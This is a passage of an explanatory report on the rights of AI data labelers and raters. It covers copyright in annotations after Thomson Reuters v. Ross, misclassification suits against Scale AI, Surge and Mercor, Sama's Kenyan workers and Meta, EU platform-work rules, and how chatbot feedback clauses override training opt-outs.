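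The Third Circuit affirmed on September 29, 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) called it the first ruling of its kind by a US appeals court. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent much of the June hearing on fair use. The opinion decides both fair use and copyrightability, and Montgomery-Reeves calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

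Authors Alliance objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges had misunderstood the merger doctrine. Ross asked the full court to reconsider, complaining that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on December 2, and Ross now plans to go to the Supreme Court (Faisal, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, 2026).

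The ruling's account of how editors write headnotes may be its most useful part for data workers. The editors follow precise guidelines, keep to 800 characters where they can, include only essential facts and generally stay with the court's own language. The Third Circuit still found a creative spark in the headnotes. Dana writes her rubrics and reasons under much the same kind of rules, so they probably qualify for copyright in the United States too. The ruling is much less helpful to someone who draws boxes.

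The rulings in the case also treat two groups of workers very differently. The editors' sentences supported a copyright, but Thomson Reuters owns it. The drafters graded the passages, and without those grades Ross's program would have had nothing to learn from. But the case was decided on the wording of the questions, and the judgment that went into the labels was never in dispute.

### Who owns what passes the test

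Dana's demonstration has an author, but she probably stops owning it when she presses "submit".

If she were an employee, her employer would have owned the text from the start, because US law treats what an employee writes as part of the job as a work made for hire and the employer as its legal author. The Supreme Court set the test for who counts as an employee under this rule in a 1989 dispute over ownership of a sculpture. Courts consider, among other things, who controls the work, who supplies the tools, and whether the hiring party pays benefits and payroll taxes. Minimum wage law uses a different test, so a data worker could in theory be an employee under wage law and a contractor under copyright law.

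A contractor owns what she writes unless she signs it away. A commissioned text is a work made for hire only if both sides agree to that in a signed document and the text is one of nine kinds: contributions to collective works, parts of films and other audiovisual works, translations, supplementary works such as forewords, compilations, instructional texts, tests, answer material for tests, and atlases. Congress drew up the list in the 1970s, largely with publishers and film studios in mind.

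Some of the statute's list fits AI work surprisingly well. A benchmark question that a developer uses to measure a model is, in ordinary language, a test, and its rubric or reference answer looks much like answer material. The statute does not specify who takes the test, though Congress presumably imagined a human. A demonstration is harder to place. It instructs a machine, but the statute defines an instructional text as one prepared for publication, and companies rarely publish their training data. The buyer's best argument is probably that the demonstration is a contribution to a collective work, the dataset. A stand-alone explanation for preferring one model answer over another fits nothing on the list, unless the buyer makes the same argument about the dataset.

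Because the list has gaps, platforms usually don't rely on it alone. Amazon set the pattern with its agreement for Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The agreement treated whatever a worker produced as a work made for hire for the customer who posted the task, and required the worker to assign any remaining rights to that customer for no extra money. Such contracts often add a license in case the assignment fails, and a promise not to assert the right to be named. US law requires a signed document for an assignment, but a click can meet that requirement. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that estate agents who clicked "yes" to a listings service's terms when uploading photographs had transferred the copyright in them to the service.

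It makes little practical difference to Dana which of the two routes applies to her text. In the United States, someone who assigns a copyright can usually cancel the transfer after 35 years, while someone who makes a work for hire never can. That right matters to songwriters, but a model answer may be out of date in 18 months.

In California, at least, a business that commissions a text under a work-made-for-hire clause and gets the whole copyright counts as the writer's employer for workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. A platform that wants Dana to be a contractor therefore has a reason to prefer a plain assignment, even though the work-made-for-hire clause would give it stronger title to her sentences.

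In Germany, authors cannot assign their copyright during their lifetime and can only grant rights of use. A contract is presumed to grant no more than its purpose requires, a rule that helped some dubbing actors and also applies to authors. But the purpose of a contract to write model answers is to train a model, so under German law the presumption would do little for Dana beyond limiting what else the buyer could do with the text.

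### "Literary material"

US screenwriters also sign away authorship, but they are far better off than Dana. A studio normally hires them on terms that make the script a work made for hire, so the studio is its legal author. Their pay and credits depend instead on whether their work counts as "literary material", a term in their union's contract that covers scripts, treatments and similar writing.

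In 2023 the writers used the term "literary material" to deal with AI. Under the rules in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, AI is not a writer, and nothing it produces can be literary material. Suppose a studio generates a full screenplay and hires a writer named Tom to fix it. If the generated text counted as a script, Tom would get the fee for a rewrite, which is much lower than the fee for a first screenplay, and he might have to fight for credit. Because it doesn't count, Tom is the first writer, and the studio has to pay and credit him as one. The studio also can't use the generated text to deny him "separated rights", which writers of original stories keep, such as the right to publish a book based on the script. It must tell him if anything it gives him includes AI-generated material, and it can't make him use a chatbot.

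The union also tells members to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, including on Zoom. A writer who pitches a story aloud gives the studio nothing in writing, but a transcript would leave it with written material it hadn't paid for.

Tom's fee follows from a definition that the union negotiated, can enforce through arbitration and has gone on strike for, so nobody has to decide whether his changes were creative enough to be original. A data platform that asks Dana to correct a machine's draft can pay her the editing rate even if she replaces nearly every sentence. If her contract treated machine drafts the way the WGA's does, the platform would have to pay her for a new answer.

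The writers' rule would be hard to copy, though. It works because nearly all the big US studios have signed the same contract, while data workers are scattered across countries and platforms, and no union bargains for most of them. The rule also only sets the price of hiring a writer and does not oblige anyone to hire one. Lambert's impression that machine-written demonstrations have largely replaced human ones suggests that data companies would often choose not to hire people.

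### Should annotators have rights, or credit?

The argument for rights is that developers are buying judgment, and the law has protected judgment before, in coin prices and in headnotes. AI companies have also had to pay for finished writing because of copyright, as Anthropic's settlement with book authors showed. It seems arbitrary that a person would get a copyright for writing an essay but not for making 600 considered rankings that carry the same amount of information, especially if the rankings did more to shape the model.

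One objection is that a right over judgments would let people own opinions. This is a serious problem for single choices but less so for collections. A law could forbid copying Dana's 600 rankings and still leave everyone free to make the same choices independently, as copyright already does. Another objection is that buyers of labels usually want agreement. They give the same item to several workers, compare the results and drop people who stray too far from the others. By that measure, a good label is one that any competent person would have given, so claiming personal authorship of it is awkward. This is a strong argument against rights in boxes, but only a partial one against rights in preferences, where workers may disagree with good reason.

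The assignment clause seems to be the decisive objection to giving labelers a property right in their work. If a legislature created such a right, the platforms' terms would transfer it to the buyers almost immediately. Developers would then have one more right to use against competitors and perhaps against researchers. A lawsuit can hurt a competitor long before a ruling. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, four years before any judge ruled that it had infringed. A right that workers could not transfer would avoid this, but then one labeler among ten thousand could block the use of a dataset. A right to payment without a veto would be more workable, but it would be a wage rule and have little to do with authorship.

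Credit is a more modest demand than authorship, because it doesn't depend on originality and excludes nobody. Film credits include drivers and caterers who have no claim to the script, and many scientific journals print a list of who did what. Dataset publishers could also name the people who labeled the data, which would at least help those workers prove their experience to their next client. A name in a list of thousands may not be worth much. Credit would also have to be optional, because some workers would rather not be named, particularly those who graded violent or sexual material.

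Some people who write demonstrations may already have a legal right to be named. In Germany, an author can decide whether a work carries their name, and keeps that right after licensing the work to someone else. Contracts can limit the right, and it covers only texts that pass the originality test, so it doesn't help someone who labels an image by drawing a box. Even the writers it covers can't find out whether their name is in a training set that stays on a company's servers.

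## Are the people who label and rate data employees?

Copyright may protect the model answer Dana writes but not the box she draws around a car. If she is an employee, minimum wage law would cover the time she spends on either task. Platforms usually sign up people like her as independent contractors, and several groups of data workers have gone to court to argue that this classification is wrong.

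### What an employee gets

A California employee must earn at least $16.90 an hour in 2026, compared with the federal minimum of $7.25. The employer also has to pay overtime, provide meal and rest breaks, and reimburse expenses the job requires, such as part of a home internet bill. It pays half of the worker's Social Security and Medicare taxes, which comes to 7.65% of wages, while a contractor pays both halves. If Dana earns $20,000 in a year from rating, the platform saves $1,530 in those taxes alone by calling her a contractor.

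Employees can usually claim unemployment benefits and compensation for injuries as well, but they don't get a guaranteed number of hours.

### Two American tests

California's Supreme Court adopted the strict "ABC test" in 2018, in the *Dynamex* case about delivery drivers, and the legislature later wrote it into the Labor Code. Under this test a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves all of the following:

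- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice.
- **B.** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C.** The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind as the work.

A company that proves two of these and fails the third still loses.

The federal test under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the 1938 law on minimum wages and overtime, is looser. Judges decide whether the worker depends economically on the company or is in business for herself. They usually consider how much control the company has, whether the worker can make a profit or loss through her own decisions, what each side has invested, how permanent the arrangement is, how much skill and initiative the work takes, and how central it is to the company's business. They weigh these factors together, so the result can be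 hard to predict.

Workers can sue under the federal law themselves, but the government has become less likely to sue on their behalf. The US Labor Department had been investigating Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells labeled data, since at least August 2024. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that the department dropped the inquiry in May 2025. That month the department also told its investigators to stop applying a 2024 rule that made workers more likely to count as employees.

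### Applying the ABC test to a chatbot rater

Suppose Dana lives in Oakland and compares chatbot answers through a platform that sells the results to an AI developer. She logs in when she likes and can skip any task. The platform sets her pay rate, gives her 30 pages of guidelines and allows 12 minutes for each comparison. Its software occasionally takes screenshots of her computer.

On part A, the platform would point out that Dana can work at midnight, work for its rivals or not log in for a month. It might compare its guidelines to a homeowner telling a painter which color to use. That comparison is fair for the guidelines, since any buyer of ratings needs them to be consistent. The timer and the screenshots are harder to explain, because homeowners rarely check on a painter every few minutes and stop paying when a door takes too long. As for flexibility, the court in *Dynamex* observed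 that a business can let its employees choose their hours and turn down assignments without making them contractors.

The platform probably loses on Part B. The court gave the example of a clothing manufacturer that hires seamstresses to work at home from its cloth and patterns. They work in the usual course of its business, unlike a plumber who comes to fix a leak. Dana resembles the seamstresses because the platform would have nothing to deliver if she and her colleagues stopped rating. The platform could reply that it only runs a marketplace and that rating is its customers' business. Uber made a similar argument about driving, and California judges rejected it. Voters then exempted app-based drivers in 2020, but data workers have no such exemption. Part B would be less clear if a bank hired Dana directly to rate its customer service chatbot, since a bank's business is banking.

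Dana's freelance business doesn't satisfy Part C for the platform, because that business is voice work. She would need to be in the rating business too, with her own clients. A similar problem arises with a doctor who checks a chatbot's medical answers, since treating patients is a different trade from grading a chatbot.

Dana's position might change when she writes a demonstration, because California exempts freelance writers, translators and editors from the ABC test if they meet several conditions. Courts then apply the older *Borello* test, from a 1989 case, which depends mainly on the company's right to control the work. In principle, the ABC test might not apply to Dana while she writes a model answer but apply an hour later when she ranks four of them. Most platforms would struggle to use this exemption, though, because the writer must be able to set or negotiate her own rates.

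The companies' case for flexibility is stronger as policy than as law. Many people fit data work around study, illness or childcare, and even a union's survey of data workers notes that they value flexible work. *Dynamex* allows flexible employment, but a platform that had to pay for every logged-in hour would probably limit who could log in and when.

### McKinney v. Scale AI

Scale AI calls its data workers "Contributors". In December 2024 a former Contributor, Steve McKinney, filed a class action in San Francisco against Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint alleges that Scale recruited people to its Outlier platform by promising $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their pay.

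King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees in such cases, gives a fuller account in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. McKinney said that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, that Scale docked their pay when a task ran past its time estimate, and that it moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. The complaint called this control "Orwellian". Scale disputed the claims.

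Other workers soon sued as well, including a group that said Scale had assigned them to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. Chloe Agape, who worked from New York, sued in May 2025. Gazetteer SF reports that Scale first took her on as a contractor, then hired her for an hourly job and later promoted her to a salaried one. She says she did similar work in all three positions and got no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee. If she is right, she didn't receive the rights that came with employee status even after Scale hired her.

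Scale agreed to settle McKinney's case for $12.5 million without admitting liability. The class covers everyone who lived in California while working as a Contributor for Scale or the related company Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. The San Francisco court has granted preliminary approval, so the lawyers can notify the class, whose members can object or opt out. Nobody gets paid until a judge grants final approval.

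King & Siegel refer to "thousands of workers", which could mean very different payments. The fund would average $1,250 each for a class of 10,000 people and $250 each for a class of 50,000. Lawyers in California class actions often receive about a third of the fund, which would cut those averages to roughly $830 and $170 before other costs. Payments in wage cases usually depend on how much each person worked, so someone who tried Outlier for an afternoon might get very little.

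The settlement leaves open whether Contributors are employees. Public enforcement can go further. In October 2026, a gig staffing company agreed to pay $2.3 million, less than a fifth of what Scale agreed to pay, and to treat all its California workers as employees. The agreement ended a suit by the city of San Francisco over delivery drivers, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*. In the ride-hailing business, Lyft agreed to pay $272.5 million, almost 22 times as much as Scale, according to Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit*. State officials called it the biggest settlement of its kind in California's history.

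### Surge AI and Mercor

Two more suppliers of AI training work face similar claims. Annotators filed a proposed class action against Surge AI in a California state court on May 20, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports their allegation that the company deliberately misclassified them, denying them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks while gaining a "major windfall in labor costs". Their work went to clients including Meta and OpenAI. Because they sued in California, the annotators can rely on the same ABC test as McKinney.

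The suit against Mercor, in a federal court in Texas, is larger. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the claim that Mercor, which supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. If each had earned $10,000 in a year, the employer's half of Social Security and Medicare taxes would have been about $23 million, nearly twice Scale's settlement. Texas has no equivalent of the ABC test for wages, so workers there mostly depend on the federal test, under which Dana's freedom to come and go would count for more than under the ABC test.

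Settlements like Scale's are one reason the law remains unsettled. A company that expects to lose under part B has good reason to settle before a judge rules, and a worker owed a few hundred dollars has little reason to refuse. Platform contracts also often send each worker's dispute to private arbitration, where the result doesn't bind anyone else.

### When does preparing for a task count as working time?

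Raters who won employee status would still face a dispute over which hours count as work. A rater may have to pass a test to join the platform, study new guidelines for each project, and then wait at the computer for tasks. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The survey is small, and a union that recruits data workers probably hears more from the dissatisfied ones, but unpaid waiting seems to be common.

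US law gives job applicants very little protection. In 1947 the Supreme Court decided that a railroad didn't owe wages to would-be brakemen for about a week of training, partly because the trainees gave the railroad no immediate advantage and sometimes slowed down its regular staff. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the supermarket chain WinCo didn't have to pay job applicants for time spent taking a drug test, because they weren't employees yet.

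Unlike those cases, a qualification test for raters can produce something the company sells. If a platform asks 200 applicants to compare answers that experts have already graded, it learns only how good the applicants are. If it mixes in pairs that nobody has graded and keeps the results, the applicants have done some of the job for free. Applicants can't tell which kind of test they are taking, but the platform could check whether any test answers went into a dataset it delivered.

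The rules protect people more once they have the job. Under federal regulations, an employer can leave training unpaid only if it takes place outside normal hours, is voluntary, isn't directly related to the job and involves no productive work. Project training fails this test because raters can't get the project's tasks without it, and it is entirely about the job.

Employers may have to pay for small preparations too. In 2022 the appeals court that ruled for WinCo found that starting up a computer was an essential part of a call center job, so workers could be owed pay for that time. A transcription and captioning company recently agreed to pay $500,000 over preparation its workers did before their official shifts, according to Law360's *Colo. Judge Finalizes Closed Captioner $500K Wage Deal*. Reading a new set of guidelines seems at least as essential to rating as starting a computer is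 to answering calls.

Waiting time is the hardest case. US courts distinguish between people whose job includes waiting, such as a firefighter playing cards at the station, and people who are off duty until called. A rater who gets a text message when tasks arrive is probably off duty. A rater who has to keep refreshing the page because tasks disappear within a minute has a much better claim that the waiting counts as work.

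The amounts depend on where the worker lives. Suppose that Dana is an employee, that the platform pays $30 an hour for rating within its time limits, and that one of her weeks looks like this:

| How Dana spends the time | Hours | What the platform pays | What California law would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating within the time limit | 14 | $420 | Nothing |
| Finishing tasks after the timer runs out | 2 | Nothing | At least $33.80 |
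| Training for a new project | 3 | Nothing | At least $50.70 |
| Refreshing the page for tasks | 5 | Nothing | At least $84.50, if she has to stay at the screen |

Under federal law she is probably owed nothing more. Courts generally divide a week's pay by the hours worked, and $420 over 24 hours is $17.50 an hour, well above the $7.25 minimum. California courts don't let employers average this way, so the platform must pay at least the state minimum wage for each unpaid hour. That adds $169 to her pay for the week if the waiting time counts as work and $84.50 if it doesn't.

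Federal averaging can also make unpaid waiting lawful at ordinary wages. The workers in the union's survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Someone with that wage and those hours who waited another eight hours unpaid would average $11.76 an hour and have no federal minimum wage claim, even if all the waiting counted as work.

### Germany's microtasker and the EU's presumption

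In December 2020, Germany's Federal Labor Court ruled in the case of a man who took small jobs through an app, mostly photographing product displays in shops and petrol stations. The platform's terms didn't oblige him to accept any job, but he completed 2,978 in 11 months, about nine a day. He sued when the platform stopped offering him work.

The court held that he had become an employee. The jobs were simple and the app prescribed how to do them. Users who completed more jobs reached higher levels, where they could take several jobs on one route, which was the way to earn a reasonable hourly rate. In the court's view, this pushed him to keep working in the way the platform wanted, even though he was free to decline each job. But the court said that an employee can't simply claim the fees agreed for a contractor. He could claim the usual wage for such work, and a lower court had to work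 out what that was.

Many labeling platforms also have levels, quality scores and better-paid projects for reliable workers. A German rater who had spent 20 hours a week for a year keeping her score high would have a decent argument that she was an employee, while one who logged in on occasional weekends would not. The ruling makes status depend on how each person used the app, so it doesn't automatically help everyone on the same platform.

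The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires courts to presume that a worker is an employee if the facts point to direction and control, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The directive includes work done entirely online, so it can cover raters as well as couriers. It applies to work performed in the EU wherever the platform is based, so it doesn't protect a labeler in Nairobi even if her platform's headquarters are in Berlin.

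The EU's Platform Work Directive doesn't define direction and control. The European Commission first proposed five criteria, any two of which would have triggered the presumption of employment, but governments couldn't agree on them and left the matter to national law, collective agreements and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Two raters doing the same task for the same platform could therefore be classified differently in different countries, though the platform should bear the burden of proof in both.

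Some of the directive's other rules apply even to people who are genuinely self-employed. A human, not an algorithm, must decide to suspend or close someone's account, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. This could help data workers a great deal, because a platform can end a rater's work overnight by cutting off her access, without formally dismissing her.

A worldwide standard would reach further. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency, governments, unions and employers agreed in June 2025 to aim for a binding convention on platform work and a non-binding recommendation, and set the final negotiations for June 2026. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and governments that compete for outsourced work have a reason to hesitate to ratify.

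### Kenya, where the question is whose employees they are

Many Kenyan data workers take jobs on online platforms and cannot name an employer. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography and took his instructions from an algorithm. Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health care, and for an end to strict confidentiality agreements.

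Workers at Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, were in a better position. They had formal jobs, and Sama advertised living wages, medical cover and counseling. Their lawsuits concern Meta, which paid for much of the work but said it employed none of them.

The first was by Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama and tried to organize a union there in 2019. Sama dismissed Motaung. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, recounts a report that Sama's dismissal letter accused Motaung of putting its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed Motaung for bullying and coercing colleagues. Motaung sued both companies in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and poor mental health support.

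Meta replied that a Kenyan court had no power over a company based in the United States and Ireland. The judge kept Meta in the case in February 2023, partly because it sold advertising and offered its products in Kenya, according to a 2026 review of the Kenyan suits by Nothias of New York University. The next month, more than 180 moderators sued after Meta closed the moderation hub that Sama ran. They alleged that they had been unfairly dismissed and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. A judge held that Meta was their "true employer", in part because the moderators reviewed posts in Facebook's own software.

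That reasoning could matter to data workers elsewhere, since an AI developer's labeling tool can also determine what a contractor's staff see and in what order. But the finding came early in the case. Mediation failed in 2023. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both suits continue, and according to the Kenyan site Tech-ish, the court again postponed a ruling in the moderators' case in February 2026. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators in a separate suit want 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, or 120 million each.

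The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a petition by 35 tech workers against a bill in Kenya's parliament that they say would shield Meta and Sama from such suits. According to the petition, the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama, and the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed.

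Meanwhile, Sama had moved from moderation to labeling, still largely for Meta. On April 16, 2026, it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). Sama said it was following section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which entitles redundant employees to notice and at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service.

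Vota cites a study that put pay at Sama's delivery center at about $301 a month and the average stay in 2020 at 25 months. On those figures, a typical worker would receive about one month's wages in severance, which is more than a contractor would get but still not much. Severance for all 1,108 workers would total around $330,000, and Sama had the duty to pay it.

Sama is winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to its creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). A week later The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organization, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports its complaint that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits distances itself. Former moderators may now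 have to wait for payment alongside Sama's other creditors, so it matters much more whether Meta was also their employer.

### Does protection drive the work away?

Sama's own explanation supports people who think workers' legal claims drive companies away. By its account, it hired workers formally, they sued, and it went out of business. The investment threats that Kenya's majority leader described suggest that other companies would also rather leave than face such claims. Meta's moderation did move, and by 2025 people in Ghana were doing it through Majorel. Some of them were preparing lawsuits too.

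California offers similar evidence from other trades. Shortly before the state's ABC law took effect in 2020, Vox Media ended contracts with about 200 freelance sports writers and said it would hire 20 staff. Economists at the Mercatus Center, a research institute that favors free markets, later estimated that the law cut self-employment by 10.5% and total employment by 4.4% in the affected occupations. The pandemic began within weeks of the law taking effect, so it is uncertain how much of the decline the law caused, but it probably caused some.

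However, Scale AI's Remotasks platform stopped offering work in Kenya in March 2024, even though it treated its workers as contractors with almost no protection. The lawsuits also don't obviously explain why Sama lost its main client, Meta, which ended the contract soon after Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Nairobi were reviewing footage from its smart glasses. Vota blames Sama's dependence on Meta, which began in 2017 and which Sama's development funders had failed to treat as a risk.

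The best evidence that formal jobs are worth having comes from a randomized study of 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Vota reports that those who got both the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more a month than the comparison group and had an unemployment rate 10 percentage points lower. Those who got only the training were no better off after two and a half years. The study tested access to a particular job, with its pay, hours and colleagues, so it can't show how much of the gain came from employee status. It also took place while Sama was hiring, and nobody has measured what happened to 1,108 people with similar skills who had to look for work in the same month.

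The risk of relocation probably depends on the task. Companies can move box-drawing to another country in a few weeks. California lawyers who grade answers about California law would be harder to replace, so the ABC test threatens their jobs less, even though it raises the cost of employing them. Keeping protections weak for the easily moved work doesn't seem worthwhile, since the Remotasks workers had little protection and lost their access anyway.

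Making the client share responsibility for the workers might give it less reason to move the work. At present, a company like Meta can end a contract and leave the contractor to pay severance, face lawsuits and go bankrupt. If Kenya's courts confirm that Meta was the moderators' employer, moving the work to Ghana would protect it from future claims in Nairobi but not from existing ones.

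## When does giving feedback count as work?

One afternoon Dana spends 12 minutes on her rating platform comparing the two replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation. She picks reply B and earns $6, at a rate of $30 an hour. That evening she asks ChatGPT how to fix a curry with too much salt. ChatGPT shows two answers side by side with a prompt to choose the one she prefers, and she picks the one on the left without being paid.

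A developer can train on either choice in the same way. The evening choice is arguably better evidence of what people want, because Dana wrote the question herself and really has a salty curry. The afternoon choice probably agrees better with other raters' choices, because she follows the guidelines and the platform checks her work. Under California law, she has a good argument that she is an employee in the afternoon, but in the evening she is a customer, and the contract she accepted when she opened her account covers her choice.

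### What users give away with a thumbs-up

Consumer terms usually include a feedback clause, which lets a company use people's comments and ratings without paying for them. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the company may use feedback "without restriction or compensation". The terms don't define feedback, but Dana's choice between two answers very probably counts. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* let the company use feedback only to provide, maintain, develop and improve its services. Those purposes are still broad enough to include training, and European users aren't paid either.

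Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define feedback to include ideas, suggestions and "rating an Output in response to an Input". Anthropic may use it however it chooses and owes the user nothing. Under a separate clause, users promise to cover losses that Anthropic suffers because of their feedback. So Dana earns nothing from a rating and could in principle owe money for it, though a thumbs-up seems unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

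Most users have more reason to care about what the company collects along with the rating. The three big chatbot companies all let people turn off training, but a rating overrides that choice. OpenAI explains this in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has equivalent rules.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
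| Setting that stops training on ordinary chats | Opt-out in data controls | Opt-out in account settings | Turning off "Keep activity" |
| What the company may use if the user then gives feedback | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, with custom styles and preferences | The last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps |
| Does the opt-out cover a rated conversation? | No | No | No |

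If a user discusses her divorce in a ChatGPT thread and then clicks thumbs-up on a curry recipe in the same thread, OpenAI may train on the messages about the divorce too. With Gemini, starting a new chat for the recipe wouldn't protect her, because Google collects a day's worth of context with the feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives a storage period of up to five years for rated conversations, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three. Both companies separate this data from users' accounts, but the text of a conversation can still identify the person who wrote it.

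The companies can reasonably argue that developers learn very little from a thumbs-down without the text that provoked it, and that clicking is deliberate and voluntary. But that only justifies collecting enough of the conversation to make sense of the rating. A user who has opted out has already told the company what they want, and clicking a small icon is an odd way to reverse that choice.

The rule also applies to some business customers, whose chats Anthropic doesn't train on by default. If a lawyer clicks thumbs-down on a bad summary of a client's case, Anthropic may then use the chat for training. The firm probably chose the product partly because of that default, but a single employee can override it for that chat by giving feedback.

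Google's notice also describes trained reviewers who judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate, harmful or low quality, and who write better ones. An unpaid user who complains about an answer and a paid reviewer who corrects it may therefore be working on the same conversation.

### One word for Google

Courts have had very few chances to rule on chatbot ratings, but they have ruled on older kinds of unpaid contribution. The closest case concerns reCAPTCHA, the test that websites use to keep out automated programs. An earlier version sometimes asked people to type two distorted words. Google already knew one of them, which served as the security check. The other was a word that Google's software had failed to read in a scanned book, newspaper or photograph. Google showed this word to several people until their answers agreed, then added it to the transcription. It did some of this work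 for paying clients such as the *New York Times*.

Gabriela Rojas-Lozano typed two such words in August 2014 to get a Gmail account. She sued on behalf of everyone in her position, alleging that Google had extracted free labor without telling people what the unread word was for. In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*, Corley (2016) dismissed the suit and did not allow her to amend it.

The judge's reasoning rested mostly on how little Rojas-Lozano had lost. She hadn't claimed that she would have refused to type the word if she had known its purpose, and her lawyer admitted that he had never asked her. The judge thought it defied common sense that she would have given up a free email account rather than type it. The judge added that a reasonable consumer wouldn't expect pay for a few seconds of typing, that Rojas-Lozano had never been Google's employee, and that "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's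 damage". Users also got Gmail and more accurate books and maps in return.

Judge Corley distinguished an earlier suit, *Fraley v. Facebook*, in which users objected that Facebook had turned their "likes" into advertisements. The court let that suit proceed because California's publicity law gives people a commercial interest in their own name and face. Facebook later settled for $20 million, and users who filed claims received about $15 each. Clicking "like" takes less effort than transcribing a smudged word, but Corley could find no statute that gave the typing a value, as the publicity law did for a person's identity.

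She also held that reCAPTCHA was neither a "good" nor a "service" under California's consumer law. *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that this is odd because goods and services together are supposed to cover everything businesses offer people. The post predicted that other companies would defend themselves by arguing that what they offer is also neither.

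To show that the law ignores trifles, the judge cited cases on employees' unpaid minutes, including one against Starbucks that was then on appeal. In 2018 California's Supreme Court held in the Starbucks case that employers must generally pay for regular work of a few minutes a day. The worker's unpaid time closing the shop was worth $102.67 over 17 months. The ruling protects only employees, so it wouldn't have saved Rojas-Lozano's claim. But when the same person contributes every day, the argument that each contribution takes only a few seconds is weaker than it was in 2016.

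### Volunteers and bloggers

In the 1990s AOL, then the biggest US internet provider, relied on thousands of volunteer "community leaders" to host chat rooms and moderate message boards. They completed training, worked scheduled shifts and filed reports, and in return got free or cheaper accounts. The accounts were worth a lot while AOL charged by the hour, and much less after it moved to a flat monthly price in late 1996. Two former volunteers sued for the minimum wage in 1999.

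US wage law allows people to volunteer for charities and public bodies but is much stricter about volunteering for a company run for profit. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a religious foundation whose followers worked in its shops and service stations for food, clothing and shelter. The followers insisted that they were volunteers and wanted no wages, but the court held that they were employees and that these benefits were wages in another form. The AOL volunteers could make a similar argument about their free accounts. The judge let their case go ahead, and AOL settled in 2010 for $15 million, so no court decided whether they had been employees.

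Jonathan Tasini had written more than 200 unpaid posts for the *Huffington Post*, a news site that relied partly on thousands of unpaid bloggers, before AOL bought it for $315 million in 2011. He and other bloggers sued for $105 million, a third of the price. They argued that AOL had been unjustly enriched by their work, not that they were employees. In 2012 Judge John Koeltl dismissed the case. He reasoned that the bloggers had always known they would get exposure and no money, had repeatedly accepted those terms, and couldn't ask for a share after the site turned out to be valuable. An appeals court agreed.

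Tasini had done better in 2001, when the Supreme Court ruled for him and other freelancers whose newspaper articles publishers had put into electronic databases without permission. He owned a copyright that those publishers hadn't licensed, but in the later case he had licensed his posts and could argue only about fairness.

In *Lily Jeung et al v. Yelp Inc* (2015), people who reviewed local businesses on Yelp claimed to be its employees. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed their suit. The reviewers alleged that Yelp had "hired" and "fired" them, but the judge noted that this seemed to mean only that they had opened accounts and that Yelp had later closed them.

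### A few euros for a photograph

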